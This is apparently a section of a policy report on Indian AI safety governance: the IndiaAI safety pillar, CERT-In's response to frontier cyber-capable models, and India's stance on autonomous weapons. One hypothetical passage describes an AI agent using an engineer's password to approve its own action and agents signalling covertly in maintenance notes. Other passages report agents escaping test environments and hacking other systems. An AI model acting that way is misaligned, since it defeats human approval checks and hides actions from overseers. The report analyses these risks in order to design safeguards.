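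It is unclear how much of its safety money the Mission has spent. In February 2026 MeitY repeated the allocations to Parliament but did not break down spending by pillar, according to veda.ng, a personal website that analysed the reply. That month's budget speech contained little about risk. Takshashila's *India AI Mission* (2026), a commentary from a Bengaluru think tank, found that all 11 mentions of AI in the speech concerned its uses, in fields such as farming, education and government.

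### Does a small share mean a low priority?

Even if India took safety very seriously, it would probably spend far more on chips, because testing an AI system costs much less than building one. At the Mission's subsidised rate of 65 rupees an hour, 20.46 crore rupees would rent about 360 processors for a year, less than 1 per cent of the national pool. That is too few to train a leading model, but enough for a research team to run a great many tests on finished models. Most of the cost of testing is the salaries of the people who design the tests and interpret the results.

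The government also pays for related work under other headings. CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency, has a budget of 269 crore for 2026–27 alone, 13 times the safety pillar's five-year allocation. Some of that money presumably protects AI systems or counters attacks that use AI, though the budget does not separate them. The Mission's applications pillar also held a contest for AI tools against cybercrime, which drew 263 responses. Counting only the pillar with "safe" in its name therefore underestimates what India spends on AI risks. However, much of the additional spending protects computer networks and would not help someone turned down by a biased lender.

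The unspent money is better evidence that safety was a low priority. In 2025–26 the finance ministry cut the Mission's budget by ₹1,200 crore, nearly 59 times the safety pillar's allocation. It made cuts across MeitY because schemes had spent too little in the first half of the year. A shortage of money does not explain why the safety pillar stayed so small. Officials could have asked the Cabinet to move some of the unused money to safety, but the allocations MeitY reported in February 2026 were unchanged.

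More charitably, India may have had too few qualified teams to use more money, or the Mission's staff may have been too busy setting up the larger pillars. But Parliament also put little pressure on the Mission to do more. In its recommendations on the Mission, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology raised concerns about an Indian-built model, the price of hardware, and the power and water that data centres consume, but did not mention the safety pillar.

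### The thirteen projects

The pillar works mainly through grants. IndiaAI, the MeitY division that runs the Mission, publishes a list of themes, and universities, companies and non-profits propose projects. IndiaAI chose eight projects in the first round, in 2024, and five more in the second. In the table, "IIT" stands for the Indian Institutes of Technology, the leading public engineering universities, and "TEC" for the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the technical arm of the telecoms department.

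| Aim | Projects |
|---|---|
| Detecting fakes | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras: a deepfake detection system; IIT Mandi and the Himachal Pradesh forensic service: fake recordings and forged signatures; IIT Kharagpur: cloned voices |
| Measuring or reducing bias | IIT Roorkee: synthetic data; NIT Raipur: healthcare; IIIT Delhi and TEC: fairness tests; Digital Futures Lab and Karya: gender bias in language models for farming |
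| Protecting data | IIT Jodhpur: machine unlearning; IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and TEC: private training methods; DIAT Pune and Mindgraph: private and explainable AI for security |
| Auditing and testing | Civic Data Labs: ParakhAI; Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and TEC: Track-LLM; Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad: Anvil |

IIT Jodhpur is working on machine unlearning, which could be used when, for example, a patient withdraws consent after a model has been trained on her records. The surest remedy is to delete the records and retrain the model from scratch, but this can cost as much as the first training run. Unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model so that it performs as if the records had never been included, while keeping its other abilities. The hard part is proving that this worked, since a model may stop repeating a fact in answer to one question and still reveal it in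 answer to another.

IIT Roorkee is working on bias in training data. If a hospital's records contain few women, the institute's researchers can generate artificial records of women to balance them, so that a model learns from both sexes. But the artificial records are based on the real ones, so if doctors missed a disease in the few women they saw, the artificial records will probably lack the diagnosis too.

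ParakhAI's full title describes an open-source toolkit for "participatory" auditing, in which people affected by an algorithm help examine it. A welfare recipient may know that two men in her district share a name, but an engineer looking at overall error rates would not. Such an audit might have caught the mistake that led to Bismillah Bee losing her ration card in Telangana.

The projects and MeitY's binding rules focus on different risks. The rules for platforms deal mostly with fakes and unlawful content and barely address discrimination. Of the 13 projects, four are about bias, three are about protecting data, and only three are mainly about detecting fakes. MeitY therefore treats bias as a research problem and deepfakes as something for platforms to police. One reason may be that a rule against deepfakes needs only a definition of a fake, whereas a rule against bias needs an agreed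 way to measure it, which India does not yet have.

### What have the projects produced?

Official accounts of the pillar mostly list projects, not results. MeitY's targets for 2025–26 included a "Framework for Ethical AI" and "Eight Indigenous Tools for Ethical AI". The ministry told the parliamentary committee that the Mission had already met many of its targets, but did not say whether these two were among them.

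The most detailed public result is probably Nishpaksh, a fairness-testing tool from IIIT Delhi and TEC whose name means "impartial". A research paper from early 2026 describes it. The user first answers questions about how the AI system will work and how much harm it could do. The tool uses the answers to set limits on acceptable bias, measures whether the system's results differ between groups, and produces a score based on a TEC standard. The developers demonstrated it on COMPAS, a well-known American dataset about criminal defendants. This shows that the calculations work, but doesn't show how the tool would handle caste or an Indian welfare database.

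The number of finished tools is a poor measure of progress, because the Mission could complete all eight without any department using them. Better measures would be how many public systems auditors have checked, what faults they found and whether the owners fixed them. The 2025 Guidelines' plan for voluntary audits depends on tools like the Mission's, and a free fairness test would remove one excuse for not checking a hiring system.

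None of the 13 project titles refers to dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause serious harm if someone misused them or the system acted without control. Examples include finding unknown flaws in a bank's software and guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. The closest is Anvil, a tool for penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a language model to see whether it will leak data or ignore its instructions. This tests how vulnerable the model is to attack, not how much damage it could help someone do to others.

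Project titles are weak evidence of what the projects cover, and some of this work could become relevant to dangerous abilities. Track-LLM covers risk assessment for large language models, which might extend to those abilities, and developers can use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge. But the first call for proposals did not include work on dangerous abilities, and the themes of the second were watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. In the second call, a team that wanted to study whether a model could help build a weapon would have had to apply under "risk assessment" or "stress testing".

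### An institute without a formal existence

Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which the Mission would host a central hub, and universities, research bodies and companies would join it by taking on projects under the safety pillar. Their research would be based on Indian data and suited to the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity.

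The 2025 Guidelines gave the Institute a larger role. It would research risks, test AI systems, draft standards, advise the government's coordinating group and work with similar institutes abroad. Unlike a set of research grants, this work needs permanent staff.

The announcement did not mention staff, a budget or a legal basis. The Mission belongs to a division of the Digital India Corporation, a non-profit company that MeitY controls, and IndiaAI described the Institute as "incubated" by the Mission. The Institute therefore seems to have had no separate legal identity, and no law gave it power to demand access to a company's model. It also had no obvious funds of its own. The Cabinet had set the safety pillar's budget at 20.46 crore rupees ten months earlier. If the 13 projects shared that sum equally, each would get about 1.6 crore rupees, less than 200,000 dollars, and nothing would remain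 for the hub.

Twenty months after the minister's announcement, India had funded a group of safety projects but had not formally created the AI Safety Institute meant to connect them. The March 2026 parliamentary report includes "Establishing the AI Safety Institute" among the Mission's targets. On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, said that 13 safety projects were in place and that more would follow once the Institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A week earlier, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that without one, other countries would define AI safety for the developing world.

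The hub-and-spoke design has advantages for India. Most of the country's AI expertise is in its universities, and few researchers would leave them for a small government office. No single team could test a health chatbot in Tamil, Bengali and Marathi, because the work needs doctors and patients who speak each language. Existing laboratories can also start before the government puts up a building or recruits a director.

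The weakness of project funding is that some safety work can't be divided into projects. If an AI company offered the Indian government two weeks with an unreleased model, somebody would have to sign a confidentiality agreement, provide secure computers and assemble testers at short notice. If the model turned out to be good at breaking into power-station software, somebody would also have to decide whom to tell. A professor with a grant for fairness tools doesn't have the authority or facilities to do this. A small permanent hub could do it, but would need its own budget and staff with security clearance.

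### Has India produced no safety benchmark?

At the event where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". He added that none of the scientific models used benchmarks developed independently in India. IIT Jodhpur has two of the 13 funded projects, so Vatsa knows the field well but also has an interest in more funding for it.

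A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with an agreed scoring method, used to compare models. India needs its own because foreign benchmarks often miss local problems. An American test of prejudice will probably cover race but not caste. Safeguards can also be weaker in some languages. In 2023 researchers at Brown University found that they could often get GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to answer harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu, for which developers had less training data. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in one of India's smaller languages.

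Taken literally, Vatsa's claim is wrong if safety includes bias, as it does in the 2025 Guidelines. In 2024 researchers at IIT Bombay and their colleagues published *IndiBias*, which tests models for bias in English and Hindi. It contains 800 pairs of sentences that are almost identical except for the group they mention. A model is biased on this measure if it consistently assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. The benchmark covers caste, religion and region as well as gender and age.

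*IndiBias* is partly adapted from an American dataset, so a defender of Vatsa could reply that it is not fully independent. That objection doesn't apply to *FairI Tales*, which Nawale, Khan and colleagues at AI4Bharat, a laboratory at IIT Madras, published with others in 2025. They consulted experts on Indian society, compiled more than 1,800 topics on which prejudice was likely to appear, and wrote 20,000 scenarios about 85 castes, religions, regions and tribes. They tested 14 popular language models and found strong bias against marginalised groups.

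A narrower version of Vatsa's complaint is more convincing. These benchmarks measure prejudice. They don't test whether a model will help with a cyberattack or resist human control, and developers don't have to use them. The government could require their use without a new law, for example by making the 12 start-ups that receive the Mission's support publish their scores on an Indian bias test. That would cost little and show buyers in hospitals and government departments which models treated Indians fairly.

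### The group that coordinates policy

MeitY set up the AIGEG, the government's coordinating group on AI, on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. Vaishnaw chairs the group, although the Guidelines had proposed the Principal Scientific Adviser, and Prasada is vice-chair. The other members are senior government figures who work on policy, science and technology, security and the economy.

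As a minister, Vaishnaw, who chairs the AIGEG, can commit his own ministry, argue with other ministers as an equal and take a bill to the Cabinet, which a scientific adviser cannot do. But he is also responsible for the IndiaAI Mission, and he is the minister for railways and for information and broadcasting too. He would have to criticise himself to say that the Mission was neglecting safety. The adviser, who has no such programme to defend, might have found it easier to say so.

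The word "Economic" in the group's name reflects the January 2026 Economic Survey's call for a body to link AI policy to the labour market. The group's remit therefore covers workers who may lose their jobs, whom MeitY's advisories and platform rules do not address.

Two weeks after the group was created, officials said they expected it to press for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India, including the developers of language models and chatbots (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). They also expected it to identify jobs at risk and promote retraining. They expected most funding to go to a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education that could show measurable results within 12 to 18 months.

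The legal proposal came only five months after the Guidelines said India didn't need a separate AI law. One official told Aryan that AI raised different problems from those covered by internet rules, and that its developers had to be accountable under Indian law. But these were unnamed officials' expectations, not decisions by the group. Vaishnaw's promise of a consultation paper in October was consistent with them, but he chairs the group and is also the minister in charge of the paper, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the group contributed.

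The funding plan could leave safety research even further behind. A project that helps farmers identify a crop disease can show results within 18 months by counting farmers and harvests. A safety project may succeed by finding that a product should not go on sale, or by preventing an accident, which nobody can then count. If the AIGEG judges every project by quick, measurable benefits instead of setting different criteria for safety work, that work will look like poor value.

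A Technology and Policy Expert Committee, which the Guidelines had also proposed, advises the AIGEG on new technologies, risks and regulation abroad. Officials said its members would come from the IITs and industry. They can explain to ministers what a new model might be able to do, but the committee can't test it. The Guidelines gave that job to the Safety Institute. Until the Institute has staff and equipment, the government will have to rely on what developers report, what foreign institutes choose to share or what individual Indian laboratories happen to be studying.

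## Do Indian institutions treat the most advanced models as a danger in themselves?

Mostly they do not. Indian officials have written about people losing control of AI, and since April 2026 they have warned about particular American models by name. But nearly all their remedies apply to the banks, utilities and government departments that use AI or might be attacked with it. Developers still have no general duty to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and the government's move towards an AI law during 2026 has not yet created one.

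### Loss of control in the 2025 Guidelines

The 2025 *India AI Governance Guidelines* look further ahead than India's platform rules. Their introduction mentions speculation by some experts that AI will outperform people in communication, scientific research and creative work within a decade, and raises the question of what that would mean for governance.

They return to the subject in a passage on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Advanced systems, they warn, might set up "covert protocols" with one another, or work together in ways that worsen security threats, spread disinformation and cause "disruptive loss of control". They recommend several safeguards:

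- At critical decision points, people should be able to review or override what a system does before it causes harm.
- Where a system acts too fast for that, as in high-speed trading, designers should consider circuit breakers, automated checks or built-in limits.
- In critical sectors especially, operators should monitor and test their systems regularly, keep audit trails and have a procedure for reporting problems.

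These safeguards concern the use of AI. According to the document, India generally governs AI applications through each sector's regulator and does not regulate the underlying technology. A power company that followed the advice would log what its AI system did. The laboratory that built the model would not have to show that the model follows instructions, disclose its capabilities, or stop training at any level of ability. Even the power company's duties are only recommendations until a regulator adopts them.

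It is also unclear how much weight the drafters gave to loss of control. Their ten-point overview names the other five risk categories but not this one. The "People First" sutra calls for humans to have final control "as far as possible". In a February 2026 restatement, the Press Information Bureau changed this to "meaningful control", which is vaguer because a person can have a meaningful say in a decision without having the last word.

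### If a model disobeyed its operator

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to plan repairs and has told it never to disconnect a power line without an engineer's approval. One night the agent falls behind schedule, finds an engineer's password in a shared file and uses it to approve its own request.

The human check fails here because the control system receives a valid approval. The check would have worked if approval had required something the agent could not reach, such as a physical key card. The Guidelines call for a person at the decision point but do not specify that the check must be out of the AI system's reach.

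A built-in limit would work better. The control software could block any command to cut the last power line to a hospital, whether it came from a disobedient agent, a hacker or a tired engineer. But designers can set limits only for harms they foresee. A rule about hospital power lines would not stop the agent from copying customer records or probing another company's network.

The audit trail would show an approval in the engineer's name. An investigator might work out the truth the next morning if the agent could not edit the log. Covert coordination would be harder to find. Two agents could signal each other in ordinary-looking maintenance notes, and someone who read every word might not notice. The drafters name this danger, but the monitoring and audit trails they propose would catch it only if the monitors knew what to look for.

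Safeguards on use have the advantage of applying to any model, including one that an Indian firm downloads free from abroad and that no Indian regulator could have inspected during training. But they can't establish whether a model tends to break rules. A developer can test for this before release, for instance by giving the model tasks that are easier to finish by cheating and watching what it does. An electricity company using the model is badly placed to repeat that work. If a model causes harm while its developer is still testing it, there may be no Indian operator to apply any safeguard.

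### Mythos and the banks

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic introduced a preview of Claude Mythos, a frontier model. According to *Mythos impact* (Surabhi, 2026), the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Some of these were "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about.

Finding a flaw and building a working attack are normally separate jobs, and the time between them gives defenders a chance to install a fix. *The Making of a Mythos*, an analysis from the New Delhi defence research institute MP-IDSA, explains that Mythos could do both jobs on the same timescale. A bank that used to have weeks to repair its payment server after someone discovered a flaw might now have hours.

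Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman and Vaishnaw called in the heads of India's banks on 23 April, along with officials from the Reserve Bank and MeitY. Sitharaman described the threat from the latest AI model as unprecedented, according to state broadcaster News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). She told banks to hire the best cybersecurity specialists available, secure their systems in advance and report anything suspicious to CERT-In immediately. She also advised the Indian Banks' Association to set up a joint mechanism for responding to attacks, and wanted banks and agencies to share threat intelligence in real time. "We need something new, something far more versatile," she said afterwards, according to Outlook Business' *Sitharaman flags Mythos AI cyber threat, directs banks to boost defences*.

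Sitharaman was discussing a particular model, which is unusual in Indian AI policy. But the meeting considered the danger that someone might misuse such a model to turn software flaws into weapons. The risk was to customers and their deposits, and it was bankers who had to act. The government also asked the developer for information, though this does not mean it had the power to demand it. Vision IAS's *FM Sitharaman assesses Mythos risk on banking sector* (2026), a news summary for civil service candidates, says that India sought answers from Anthropic and that a report of unauthorised access to Mythos had added to the concern.

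### CERT-In's deadlines

Three days after the meeting, CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory on frontier AI. It named both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*. The agency warned that such models could find flaws, build attacks and run several stages of a break-in with little or no human help, which would let less skilled criminals attempt more. It told organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours. It gave small firms simpler advice, such as turning on automatic updates, and warned individuals about deepfake scams.

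The advisory lacks the statutory force of CERT-In's 2022 directions. *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026), by the law firm Khaitan & Co, argues that companies should treat the advisory as a compliance standard anyway, because CERT-In has previously asked firms to show that they followed relevant advisories.

CERT-In went into much more detail a month later. Its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), dated 25 May, gives organisations a 60-day work programme and suggests deadlines for dealing with flaws.

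| Type of flaw | Suggested deadline |
|---|---|
| Attackers already use it, and it affects an organisation's most important internet-facing systems | 12 hours, where feasible |
| Critical, and reachable from outside | 1 day |
| Attackers already use it, and it affects internal systems | 1 day, unless other documented protections are in place |
| Critical, in an important internal system | 3 days |
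| High severity | 5 days, depending on the risk |
| No patch exists | Isolate the system, restrict access or switch off the affected feature until one does |

Twelve hours is very little time for a large bank to patch a flaw, since a faulty patch could itself stop payments. CERT-In therefore lets an organisation that can't patch in time reduce or remove the exposure instead, for example by taking a server off the internet. An executive quoted in *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (Kawale and Panda, 2026) was fairly relaxed, saying that companies had always found and fixed flaws and that the only challenge was to do it much faster. The executive added that UPI, the national payments system, had some protection because only approved institutions could connect to it.

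The blueprint also advises organisations that use autonomous agents to define what the agents may do, monitor them continuously, have a way to override them and shut them down in an emergency, and require human approval for critical actions. This is close to what the 2025 Guidelines recommend on loss of control, but CERT-In presents it as ordinary security practice, alongside passwords and backups. The advice is again for users of models. CERT-In asks organisations to test AI systems for unsafe outputs and resistance to manipulation, but it does not ask the companies that build the models to prove anything before selling them.

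### The financial regulators

On 5 June Swaminathan J, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, said the bank had issued advisories to the institutions it regulates and was "fully prepared" for threats of this kind. According to Kawale and Panda's unnamed sources, the bank wanted each institution to assess its defences against the new threats, get its board to approve the assessment, and produce a plan with deadlines by the end of the month. The work included using AI to attack the institution's own systems before criminals did. The Securities and Exchange Board of India, which regulates the stock market, set up a task force on AI threats.

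Neither the finance ministry nor the Reserve Bank treated this as a reason to slow AI adoption. In July the Reserve Bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told bank chiefs to use AI to cut costs and reach more customers, and to strengthen their cybersecurity, according to IANS's *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity* (2026). Free Press Journal's *India Plans National Cybersecurity Strategy For Finance Sector With AI Risk Focus* reports that an inter-ministerial group was preparing a cybersecurity strategy for the financial sector with more than 50 recommendations, including common standards for reporting incidents.

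The warnings continued in early November, when CERT-In and the home ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre alerted banks, other lenders and financial technology firms to a trend of fraud that begins with a cyberattack, according to webindia123's *14C warns Banks, NBFCs of AI-powered Cyberattacks* (2026). Later that month, Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026) described financial firms hiring security chiefs under pressure from the Reserve Bank, amid a shortage of skilled people. That shortage limits what any advisory can achieve, because an institution with nobody to install patches won't meet a 12-hour deadline.

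### Who in India could use Mythos?

A model that finds flaws is also useful to defenders, so Indian institutions wanted access to it. By early June Anthropic had extended Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 further countries, including India. Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI* reports that the Reserve Bank was still waiting to learn which Indian companies would take part. Financial technology firms had asked Anthropic for access under controlled conditions and were waiting for an answer in mid-June, according to Kawale and Panda. The firms also worried that letting a foreign model examine a payment system might break rules on keeping data in India and could reveal to outsiders how the system works.

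*CERT-In's AI Vulnerability Blueprint* (2026), a blog post by the security software vendor Qualys, reports that on 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, and that both models went offline worldwide. It is unclear which Indian organisations lost access, or when any regained it.

Qualys argues that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, because publicly available models had similar abilities. It cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that GPT-5.5 was statistically tied with the Mythos preview on expert hacking tests. Qualys has a commercial interest in alarming its customers, but CERT-In had also named GPT-5.5 alongside Mythos. If public models are nearly as good, an Indian bank could start defending itself without waiting for Anthropic. A consultant at EY India gave Kawale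 and Panda much the same advice.

The order also showed that a foreign government could cut off an Indian bank's security tools overnight. The 2025 Guidelines had listed geopolitical disruption of AI supply as a risk, though they were mainly concerned with access to AI for growth. By June, dependence on foreign AI also affected the safety of bank accounts. An Indian institution that could test models itself would only partly reduce the problem, because it would still need the developer, and possibly the US government, to give it access to them.

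### When the attacker is an AI agent

Officials have said much less about AI systems that break into computers without a criminal directing them. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission gave the clearest Indian response. At the 7 October trade event where he discussed the Safety Institute, he said that Mythos and an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, showed a dire need for regulation and guardrails, Business Standard reported. He also called for India to help write the rules.

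Shrivastava put two different problems together. The finance ministry worried that a criminal might use Mythos, and restricting access or patching software helps with that. In the Hugging Face case, the agents belonged to a well-known company, so keeping criminals away from a model does nothing to prevent that sort of accident. Accidents like this call for secure test facilities, limits on what agents can reach and a duty on the developer to report failures.

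India already has part of the reporting system. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into an Indian company, CERT-In's directions would require the company to report the incident within six hours of noticing it. But the company might not notice. If the developer discovered its own mistake first, it might tell the company, the public or the American authorities. The incident database proposed in the Guidelines would encourage the developer to tell the Indian government too, but would not require it.

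Neither criminals nor a runaway agent can exploit a flaw that has been patched, so CERT-In's advice would have some value against a runaway agent, even though CERT-In was thinking mainly of criminals.

### From "not needed" to a promised law

In November, the 2025 Guidelines rejected a separate AI law for the time being, as "not needed given the current assessment of risks". On 19 December the government told the upper house of Parliament that a single law covering every sector was unnecessary at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Both statements left the government room to change its mind if the risks changed.

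By July 2026 Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, thought existing law might no longer be enough. In a television interview that month he said people around the world now believed AI needed regulation. His main evidence was that the United States, once "the loudest voice against AI regulation", was now restricting access to certain frontier models. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) also quotes him as wanting a "well-calibrated set of rules" with guardrails that AI platforms must follow. He warned that a law able to keep up with the technology would take time. India had exchanged views with the European Union and with members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative in which governments discuss AI infrastructure and access to computing power.

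Krishnan's argument was partly about what other governments were doing. The June order shows that the US government considered some models dangerous enough to control, but the order was meant to keep them from foreigners, including Indians. An Indian law couldn't copy that approach, because India has no comparable models to withhold.

Vaishnaw made the first firm promise on 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report on AI. MeitY would publish a consultation paper within 30 days, and the paper would form the basis for regulations. He described its contents in some detail:

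- Its most important subject would be "safety related to AI use", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He singled out deepfakes, which he said lured people into believing and doing the wrong things.
- It would cover psychological risks, retraining for workers and ways to include everyone in the benefits of AI, as Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* reports.
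- It would take a techno-legal approach, with industry doing most of the regulating, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026).

He also announced that only companies on an approved list would be able to bid for AI projects in central and state government departments. This resembles NITI Aayog's 2021 idea of using public contracts to enforce good practice. The list could keep careless suppliers out of welfare offices, though its effect on safety will depend on what companies must show to join it.

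Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, telling a conference in Delhi that the risks of AI now warranted a law and additional regulation, and that human oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses. EconoTimes notes that he didn't say what had changed the government's position. He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly but proposed no specific duties for them. He also wanted leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology.

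The 30-day deadline for the paper passed on 7 November. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that the paper was late and that MeitY had cited developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper linked the delay to global concern about AI and encryption. On 5 December, in a joint statement on advances in cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The announcement could explain why officials wanted more time in December, but the paper was already four weeks late by then.

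### A new danger, or old ones made worse?

Indian officials may have changed their minds about which risks matter. The Guidelines based their argument against a law on the "current assessment of risks", so a minister who says the risks now warrant one implies that the assessment has changed. The finance minister and CERT-In reacted to what particular models could do, whereas MeitY's content rules take little account of a model's abilities. Developments in advanced models would also be a strange reason to delay the paper if it were only about deepfakes and retraining.

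Each of these points has a weakness. The delay is probably the most suggestive, but a ministry that has missed its own deadline has an obvious motive to blame events. The April warnings concerned fraud, stolen data and disrupted services. CERT-In was set up to deal with such attacks long before Mythos, and AI made them faster and cheaper. Officials were already discussing a legal framework for AI developers in late April, and the reason they gave was that developers should be accountable under Indian law.

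Vaishnaw's speech of 8 October is better evidence of the government's priorities, because he went through the contents of the planned paper. He spoke about false content, jobs and the use of AI, all of which the government had worried about for years. IANS also mentions cyberattacks as background to his remarks, but its report does not mention pre-release testing or models that resist their operators.

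The older concerns explain most of what the government has done so far. Mythos made cyber risk more urgent and prompted ministers to discuss a model's abilities, which they had rarely done before. They still treat those abilities as dangerous chiefly because criminals might misuse them. Shrivastava's remark about the Hugging Face attack is an exception, but it was one comment at a trade event.

The consultation paper could change this assessment. If MeitY proposed that developers hand over safety test results before releasing a model in India, or tell CERT-In when their agents enter an Indian network, it would be regulating the models themselves for the first time since March 2024, when it withdrew its demand for prior permission.

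## What does India argue about autonomous weapons and military AI?

India argues that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that each state should implement any further rules through its own national system. Its diplomats accept that letting machines make life-and-death decisions raises legal and ethical questions. But the definition of autonomous weapons they proposed in 2025 would exclude many of the weapons other countries want to restrict. In September 2026 India joined a consensus on a broader description, but asked for more deliberation while many other states wanted to negotiate a treaty.

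The diplomats work largely apart from the officials who make India's civilian AI policy, and the 2025 Guidelines mention autonomous weapons only in passing.

### A forum where any state can say no

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes it as a 1980 framework with five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. It has 128 member states, including the United States, Russia, China and Pakistan. India (2024) told the annual meeting that it was a party to the convention and all five protocols.

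The convention's members discussed autonomous weapons informally from 2013 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Pradhan (2025), writing for the defence research institute MP-IDSA. Despite its name, the group consists mostly of national delegations of diplomats, lawyers and officers. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. This gives military powers a reason to keep taking part, since nobody can outvote them, but it also makes progress very slow. The convention's most recent protocol dates from 2003.

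India chaired the group in 2017 and 2018 through its disarmament ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill. The group agreed ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, in 2019, after India had handed over the chair. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* cites the group's 2019 report for the full list. The principles, which aren't binding, include the full application of the law of war, human responsibility for decisions to use a weapon, and safeguards against terrorists acquiring the technology. Three others have appeared in almost every Indian statement since. They hold that new technology might help armies obey the law, that the talks should not hamper peaceful uses, and that the CCW is the right place to balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

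In 2023 the members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair called this "a carefully crafted formula" in the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. An "instrument" could be a binding protocol or voluntary guidelines, so states that wanted a treaty could work on the same text as states that opposed one.

### India's working paper of May 2025

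India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a three-page working paper dated 16 May 2025, is the fullest statement of its position. It uses three military terms for the human role in an attack. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack without a person's approval, "on the loop" if it attacks by itself but a supervisor can stop it, and "out of the loop" if nobody approves the attack or can stop it.

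India defines full autonomy as a human being out of the loop in the "cumulative execution" of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A weapon must do all three without a person to meet this definition, so it isn't fully autonomous if an officer selects the target and the machine does the rest.

India wants rules only for weapons that are lethal in both design and effect and are "designed for use against humans". It argues that the ethical problem comes from delegating life-and-death decisions to machines, which has implications for human dignity.

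India would exclude weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop, as well as uncrewed vehicles, which it doesn't define.

States would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in compliance" with international humanitarian law, which requires armies at war to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. The expert group would identify suitable rules for the use of all other lethal autonomous weapons.

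The ban would add little, because it is already illegal to use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Writing the rule down could still be useful if states then agreed how to test for compliance. India's starting point is common, since many supporters of a treaty want to ban some systems and regulate others, but they disagree with India about how much more the ban should cover.

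India proposes that each state apply the rules "in accordance with national policies and requirements". Safeguards such as automatic deactivation, certification and regular training for commanders would be voluntary. India suggests that states exchange good practices and risk assessments, but it doesn't propose any outside check on whether they follow the rules.

India also calls human judgement and oversight "essential", but says they may take various forms and come at various stages of a weapon's life. Under this wording, a decision engineers make months before a battle might count as human oversight. India would always hold the human operator or user responsible for using the weapon. This would keep people from avoiding responsibility by blaming the machine, but it could be hard on a soldier whose weapon behaves in a way that neither she nor its designers foresaw.

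Two of the paper's general principles resemble India's civilian AI policy. India says that technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and that regulation should cover a system's use and effects but not its components. The 2025 Guidelines likewise govern applications of AI but not the underlying technology.

### Applying the definition to a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft with no pilot. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. India's armed forces have bought both Israeli and Indian models. Suppose the army sends one over a valley to hunt for air-defence radars, and the munition can work in three modes:

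- In approval mode, an operator watches the video and confirms each attack.
- In veto mode, the munition attacks unless the operator stops it within a few seconds.
- In solo mode, which it enters when the enemy jams its radio link, it finds, chooses and hits a radar by itself.

India's proposal would exclude the munition in approval and veto modes if the army already has it in service. A new model with the same controls is a harder case, because India would exclude only weapons "already in use". The new model might fall among the "other" autonomous weapons that the group could regulate, but India's paper is unclear on this.

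In solo mode, the munition carries out all three functions without a person, so it meets India's test for full autonomy. It would probably still fall outside the rules, because its designers built it to destroy radars, not people, even though the explosion may kill the radar's crew. It is also an uncrewed vehicle in the ordinary sense. India may have meant to exclude only remotely piloted or unarmed vehicles, but it didn't say so, and nearly every autonomous weapon that can move has no crew.

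A new border gun tower built to detect and shoot people without human supervision is the kind of weapon that would clearly stay within India's framework. India would ban its use only if it could not comply with the law of war, and the owner might argue that it could comply in a fenced zone that no civilian ever enters.

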